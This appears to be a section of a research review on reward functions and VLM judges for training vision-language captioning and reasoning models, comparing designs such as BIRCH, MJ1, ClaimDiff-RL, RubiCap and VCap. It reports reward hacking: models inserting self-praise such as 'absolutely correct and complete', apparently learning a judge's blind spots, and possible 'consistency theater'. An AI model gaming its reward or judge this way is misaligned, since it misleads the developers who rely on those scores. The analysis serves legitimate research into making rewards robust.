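In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used a rule-based reward that is hard to fault, with half a point for a correct answer and half for the right format. They found that a VLM can earn this reward and still learn little about using images.

Qwen2.5-VL-3B was first trained on geometry problems, with variations in what accompanied each question. All the models in the table received the real images at test time. Before training, accuracy was 0.175.

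| Provided in training | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Real image | +0.238 |
| Text derived from the image | +0.171 |
| Nothing | +0.137 |
| Gray rectangle | +0.125 |

Training without images gave more than half of the improvement. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the gray rectangles gave 78% of it. But all the trained models still needed the images at test time, and none gained more than 0.05 without them. A blind test would therefore show that these models depend on the image, but not that they learned to use it during this training.

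Longer training with real images even made the model worse on one visual test. Ye and colleagues trained the smaller model for 400 steps in two runs and also tested it on pairs of coordinate plots that share a question but have different correct answers. Accuracy on the geometry problems rose to 0.436 and 0.453, but the share of pairs the model answered correctly for both plots fell from 0.455 to 0.407 and 0.413.

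The researchers then designed training questions that require the image. One asks for the x-coordinate of the point with the smallest y-coordinate, so the model has to find the point before it can read off the value. After 100 steps, the larger model's accuracy on plots with 20 points, more than any plot it had trained on, rose from 0.425 to 0.875. Training on gray rectangles instead produced essentially no gain.

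In one variant, the model received the real plot and a caption from which it could read the answer. After 30 steps, it got 97% to 99% of its training answers right and earned nearly the full reward. The researchers then tested it on new plots without captions.

| Training, 30 steps | Gain in finding the right point and value |
|---|---|
| Plots only | +0.323 |
| Plots with captions | +0.120 |

Both runs had the image and the same reward, but the caption removed almost two thirds of the gain. The reward curve did not show this loss. Even in the run with only plots, the reward was above 0.97 by step 13, while the model kept getting better at finding points until about step 75.

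Developers can get most of the benefit without replacing all their training data. A mix with one third of the new questions gave a gain of 0.275, compared with 0.330 for the new questions alone and −0.010 for ordinary data alone. The mix also preserved accuracy on ordinary questions, whereas training only on plots lowered it from 0.509 to 0.419. These results come from coordinate plots and one family of models, and nobody has yet repeated the caption experiment with photographs.

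### Which results resemble the CIDEr case

Training on CIDEr produced better captions but also meaningless endings. The closest match is CapRL's run with the Qwen judge, a learned scorer with sensible instructions, which produced more useful captions but also paragraphs of self-praise. The run with UnifiedReward is more like the Cobra Effect experiment, because the captions only got worse. The robot experiment did not involve captions, but it is the best evidence that training can exploit a learned visual judge, because the simulator recorded the true result.

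The outcome-only reward of Yao and colleagues is a weaker parallel. They made it lopsided on purpose, so the 48.1% rate shows how far a bad rule can push a model, not how often developers' actual rewards fail. Their two keyword rewards are more realistic and work much like the old metrics. One counts words from a reference, as ROUGE does, and the other compares a response with a list of objects, as CHAIR does.

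The rewarded answers in Ye and colleagues' caption experiment were correct, so it isn't an example of reward hacking. It has a precedent in captioning, where CIDEr gave a model the same credit for "fork" whether the model had detected a fork in the photograph or guessed from the plate that there was one. A more accurate judge can catch wrong guesses, but it has no basis for lowering the score of a correct one.

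None of these studies trained a model on rewards from any of the judges that reacted strongly to swapped images, such as Gemini-3-Pro, and none had people check the resulting captions. Whether such a judge would stay more reliable during training is still unknown.

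## Judges and rewards redesigned to check the image

Most of the judges and learned rewards described so far produce a verdict directly from an image and an answer. Five designs from 2026 add intermediate steps in which a model checks individual statements. BIRCH and MJ1 choose between two answers, while ClaimDiff-RL, RubiCap and VCap provide rewards for training captioning models.

One of the earlier captions of the horse photograph was plain ("Two horses stand by a fence"), and another was detailed but included an invented farmer. The five designs handle this error quite differently.

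### BIRCH corrects the answers first

Zou and colleagues developed BIRCH to reduce informativeness bias, judges' preference for detail over accuracy. It requires no training, only two prompts:

1. The judge corrects each answer against the image and removes unsupported claims, with a note explaining why. It then merges the corrected answers into one reference.
2. The judge compares the original answers with this reference and picks the better one.

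In the example, the first step should remove the farmer and leave "Two brown horses stand beside a red fence". In the second step, the farmer is the only detail that the reference doesn't support. But the reference does support the brown horses and the red fence, so the judge still has to decide whether those two details outweigh the invented one.

The table shows results on MLLM-as-a-Judge, before and after adding BIRCH.

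| Judge | Accuracy | Accuracy when the less informative answer is better | Informativeness bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.5% → 75.8% | 26.3% → 45.3% | 59.0 → 44.8 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 65.3% → 75.1% | 29.3% → 50.7% | 52.9 → 35.9 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 66.9% → 73.4% | 39.3% → 52.0% | 40.6 → 31.4 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 59.2% → 63.1% | 39.1% → 44.4% | 29.5 → 27.5 |

The paper's headline figures are a reduction in bias of up to 17% and a performance gain of up to 9.8%. Both are in percentage points and come from Llama, whose bias fell by about a third in relative terms. On VL-RewardBench, the eight judges gained between 2.6 and 5.8 points.

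On MLLM-as-a-Judge, always picking the more informative answer is right 68% of the time, and five of the eight judges now beat that. But when the less informative answer is better, even the improved judges are right only about half the time.

Simpler references didn't work as well. When GPT-4o wrote a caption of the image and used it as the reference, its accuracy fell slightly, to 65.8%. In the earlier park example, the caption didn't mention whether a name was visible, so the judge still accepted the invented one. When the judge used its own answer to the question as the reference, it rejected true details that its answer had left out. BIRCH avoids both problems by building the reference from the details in the two answers being judged.

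This can also carry a mistake into the reference. In one case, a chart showed 5,200 million likes for a TikTok user. One answer gave that number, and a longer one gave 5.2 million. The judge put 5.2 million in the reference and then chose the longer answer. In another case, the reference was reliable, but the judge still preferred a more detailed response that didn't answer the question.

Zou and colleagues tested the effect of removing the image only on judges without BIRCH. Rewriting the two answers might help a judge even without the image, for instance by exposing contradictions between them, so it is unclear how much of BIRCH's gain comes from using the image. BIRCH also roughly doubles the time per comparison, from 3.9 to 7.5 seconds for one of the smaller judges.

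### MJ1 writes down observations before judging

*MJ1* (Kumar, Feng and Tang, 2026) trains a judge to work in a fixed order. The judge describes the images, lists the claims in each answer, checks those claims against its descriptions, compares the answers on several criteria and gives each a score from 1 to 10, with no ties. The descriptions come first because VLMs pay less attention to an image as they write more text.

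For the horse photograph, the judge should note two brown horses and a red fence, then list "a farmer looks on" as a claim and find nothing in its notes to support it. But if its notes wrongly include a farmer, the claim will pass.

Kumar and colleagues started with Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion at a time. They first trained it to imitate examples of this kind of reasoning, then used GRPO with

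reward = format (up to 0.2) + correct verdict (0 or 1) + consistent verdict (0 or 1).

To check consistency, a program swaps the two answers and the judge's notes about them. The judge then rewrites only its evaluation and scores, and earns the point if it still prefers the same answer. Before the researchers added this reward, the judge picked the first answer about twice as often as the second. Afterwards, it picked the two almost equally often.

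The table shows accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench 2. The reasoning task is the closest to judging written answers about an image.

| Judge | Text to image | Image editing | Mixed text and images | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen model | 60.0% | 59.5% | 57.3% | 57.3% | 58.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4% | 74.9% | 76.4% | 79.5% | 76.3% |
| MJ1 | 80.2% | 78.1% | 73.5% | 76.4% | 77.0% |

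An improvement of more than 18 points is impressive for such a small model. The lead over Gemini 3 Pro is small enough to be due to chance, and Gemini leads by three points on the reasoning task.

Without training, the prompt raised accuracy from 62.4% to 66.2% on image editing and from 53.4% to 55.1% on reasoning. Each test used 500 pairs, so the gains amount to 19 more correct verdicts on image editing and eight or nine more on reasoning. The smaller gain in particular could easily be chance.

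### Consistent verdicts can still ignore the image

Kumar and colleagues also gave the untrained model real images, images shuffled between samples, or a gray square. Its verdicts were most consistent when it was given the real images, less consistent with the gray square, and least consistent with the shuffled images. Its accuracy fell close to chance with either the gray square or the shuffled images.

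The researchers take this as evidence that consistency measures whether the reasoning agrees with the image. But part of the test involved image editing, where no judge could do well without the pictures. The test also didn't include the trained judge, so it can't show whether training made MJ1 more dependent on the image.

A judge that always picks the longer answer would be perfectly consistent when the answers swap positions, without using the image. A judge that wrongly notes a farmer in the image would also be consistent, because the swap keeps its original notes and it would pick the farmer caption in both positions. That wrong but consistent verdict would earn as much reward as a correct verdict that changed after the swap.

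Kumar and colleagues concede that a model could learn such "consistency theater", though they consider this difficult. They note that the consistency reward encourages use of the image only if the training data contain pairs that can't be judged from text alone. The same is true of the reward for correct verdicts.

### ClaimDiff-RL scores the differences between two captions

*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) trains a captioning model with a reward based on individual errors. Gemini-3-Pro-Preview receives the image, the model's caption and a reference caption that Gemini wrote earlier. It lists the differences between the captions, checks each one against the image and records any errors in either caption. A correct detail doesn't count as an error just because the reference lacks it.

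By default, an error in style has a weight of 1, a missing detail 1.25 and a false claim 1.6. One version of the reward is

reward = 1 − (sum of the caption's error weights) / (1.6 × number of differences).

Another version compares the caption's errors with the reference's and gives more than half the maximum reward if the caption has fewer or milder ones.

Suppose the reference correctly says that two brown horses stand beside a red fence, one resting its head on the top rail. The first version of the reward would then give these scores:

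| Caption mentions | Errors | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Brown horses, red fence, farmer | false farmer, missing head | 0.11 |
| Brown horses, red fence | missing head | 0.22 |
| Brown horses, red fence, farmer, head on rail | false farmer | 0.00 |

Removing the farmer doubles the reward, as it should. But keeping the farmer and adding the true detail about the head lowers the reward to zero, because the formula averages the differences and mentioning the head removes the milder of the two errors. In long captions with many error-free differences, adding a missing detail normally raises the reward.

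The paper compares this with rewards in which Gemini gave the whole caption one score from 0 to 10. Training on a single score quickly reduced hallucinations, but the captions became much shorter and left out more. On Capability, a benchmark for detailed captions, the average F1 score was 69.5 before reinforcement learning. It fell to 67.9 after training on a single score with a reference and to 65.8 without a reference. The version of ClaimDiff-RL that also counts the reference's errors raised it to 71.5.

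Developers have to trade hallucinations against omissions, but they can choose the balance. With equal weights for all errors, that version's captions averaged 2.18 hallucinations and 0.49 missing facts. With weights of 1, 1.5 and 2, they averaged 1.32 hallucinations and 0.92 missing facts.

**Gemini, which had provided the training rewards, also decided what counted as a hallucination in this test**, although the 160 test images had human-written captions. Three experts checked about 300 of its labels and agreed with 87%. GPT-5.2's hallucination counts correlated with Gemini's at 0.65 for the model before reinforcement learning, but at only about 0.45 for the two trained models. The paper's explanation is that the remaining errors were subtler. The correlation could also have fallen because the models learned which errors Gemini overlooks.

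There were other signs of reward hacking. The researchers stopped every run at step 200 because performance got worse after that. They also penalized phrases like "possibly" and "might be", which appeared about twice as often without the penalty.

**The judge found fewer errors without a reference.** When the researchers removed the human reference caption, Gemini found 0.97 hallucinations per caption instead of 1.52, and 0.44 missing facts instead of 0.80. The prompt changed too, so the reference may not explain the whole difference, but even a strong judge given the image apparently misses many errors unless another text draws attention to them. The paper acknowledges that the judge is less likely to evaluate anything the reference leaves out.

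### RubiCap turns captions into a checklist

*RubiCap* (Huang, Salekin and colleagues, 2026) had five VLMs describe each training image. Gemini 2.5 Pro then received the image, these five captions and one from the model being trained, and wrote a rubric of pass-or-fail criteria covering what that model had missed or got wrong. A detail counted as correct if at least three of the five VLMs agreed on it.

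During training, a small language model checks each new caption against the rubric. The reward is the share of criteria that the caption meets, with each criterion weighted from 1 to 3 by importance.

If the model's first caption included the farmer, the rubric might give three points for not mentioning a person and two for mentioning the head on the rail. The original caption would earn a reward of 0. Removing the farmer would raise the reward to 0.6, and then also mentioning the head would raise it to 1.

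But the language model never receives the image, and the rubric doesn't change during training. If the captioning model later invents a dog, no criterion covers it. The language model is prompted to fail captions that hallucinate details "not found in the rule", but without the image it can't tell an invented dog from a real one. Scorers that have only reference captions have the same problem. As with the retrained CLIPScore, fixing a scorer's known mistakes doesn't guarantee that it will avoid new ones.

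The main evidence for RubiCap is its win rate with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The table compares rewards on 500 held-out images. The two single-score rewards came from Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Training reward | 7B model vs. itself before training | 7B model vs. human-written captions | 3B model vs. itself before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 59.6% | 56.2% | 54.0% |
| Single score | 66.2% | 61.0% | 64.0% |
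| Single score with reference | 67.2% | 59.4% | 7.8% |
| RubiCap | 70.8% | 67.4% | 68.6% |

With the 7-billion-parameter model, RubiCap's lead over the single scores is modest in the first column and larger in the second. With the 3-billion-parameter model, the single score with a reference failed completely. The model learned to write that its description was "absolutely correct and complete" instead of describing the image. The judge was more than twice as large as this model, so a larger judge doesn't necessarily prevent such exploits.

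Huang and colleagues also found self-praise in the captions of CapRL-3B, which was trained with a question-answering reward. Self-praise doesn't help answer the questions, but the reward doesn't penalize it.

A win rate from GPT-4.1 is weak evidence for a model trained on another judge's scores, because the two judges may share preferences. Huang and colleagues therefore ran the same caption ranking with four judges, and RubiCap-7B came first with all of them, ahead of VLMs with 32 and 72 billion parameters. One of the four, GPT-5, had also written captions for the rubrics.

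More independent evidence comes from people and from training other models. Recruited experts preferred RubiCap-7B's captions to those of the baselines. VLMs trained on captions from RubiCap models averaged 43.0% to 43.2% on nine benchmarks, compared with 41.8% for one trained on GPT-4V's captions. These results suggest that the captions are better overall, but they don't measure how many invented details remain.

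### VCap uses references as spot checks

In *VCap* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a VLM compares a caption with a reference and looks for facts that the caption leaves out and statements that contradict the reference. It counts a problem only if the image confirms it, so errors in the reference shouldn't lower the reward. It then scores the caption from 0 to 10 for correctness, completeness and text quality, and the reward combines the three scores. Self-praise in the caption lowers the text-quality score.

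Lu and colleagues argue that even a weak reference can train a model to write better captions than the reference itself. They assume that an image contains N facts and that the reference mentions m of them at random. If a caption has k false statements, the probability that none of them concerns a fact in the reference is

(N − m)/N × (N − m − 1)/(N − 1) × …, with k factors.

If there are 50 facts and the reference mentions 10 of them, a single false statement goes undetected 80% of the time, but the chance that five false statements all go undetected is only 31%. A shorter reference catches fewer errors, but the best strategy is still to include every true fact and no false ones, so in this model a poor reference only slows training.

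However, real references aren't random samples. If they consistently leave out details like the head on the rail, the reward neither encourages a model to include them nor catches errors about them.

The calculation also assumes that every false statement replaces a true one, as when a caption calls the red fence blue. The false mention of a farmer is an addition, and a reference that doesn't mention people doesn't contradict it, so a VLM that follows the two checks strictly would not penalize it. ClaimDiff-RL would, because it also checks details that appear only in the model's caption.

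VCap's results are still strong. Lu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model, had it write new references, and then used those references to train another copy of the original model.

| Model | Factuality (CapMAS) | Coverage (CapMAS) | DCScore (DecapBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B before training | 76.3 | 71.3 | 65.7 |
| VCap, first round | 81.5 | 74.0 | 69.5 |
| VCap, second round | 86.4 | 74.2 | 70.4 |
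| GPT-5.4 | 82.0 | 73.9 | 70.1 |

On the video benchmark VCapsBench, the share of questions that the captions covered rose from 71.7% to 83.6%, but the share of covered questions answered incorrectly also rose, from 11.8% to 13.7%.

In a test on 500 images, people rated VCap's captions as the most factually correct. This is the most direct human evidence of accuracy for any of the three training rewards. The reward itself matched people's preferences in only 61.1% of comparisons between models, where guessing would give 50%.

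### Which tests the five papers include

In the table, "not reported" means that a paper's main results don't include the test.

| Design | Blind test | Image-swap test | Hallucinations labeled by people | Human ratings after training on the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIRCH | Only for judges without BIRCH | Not reported | Not reported separately | No model trained on it |
| MJ1 | Only before training | Only before training | Not reported | No model trained on it |
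| ClaimDiff-RL | Not reported | Not reported | Experts checked about 300 of Gemini's labels | Not reported |
| RubiCap | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Experts preferred its captions |
| VCap | Not reported for the finished reward | Not reported | People rated overall factual correctness | Rated most factually correct |

None of the main results includes an image-swap test of the finished judge or reward, although one would need no new human labels. For BIRCH, MJ1, ClaimDiff-RL and VCap, researchers could rescore the same answers with unrelated images. For RubiCap, they would have to swap the images before Gemini writes the rubrics, because the reward doesn't use the image after that.
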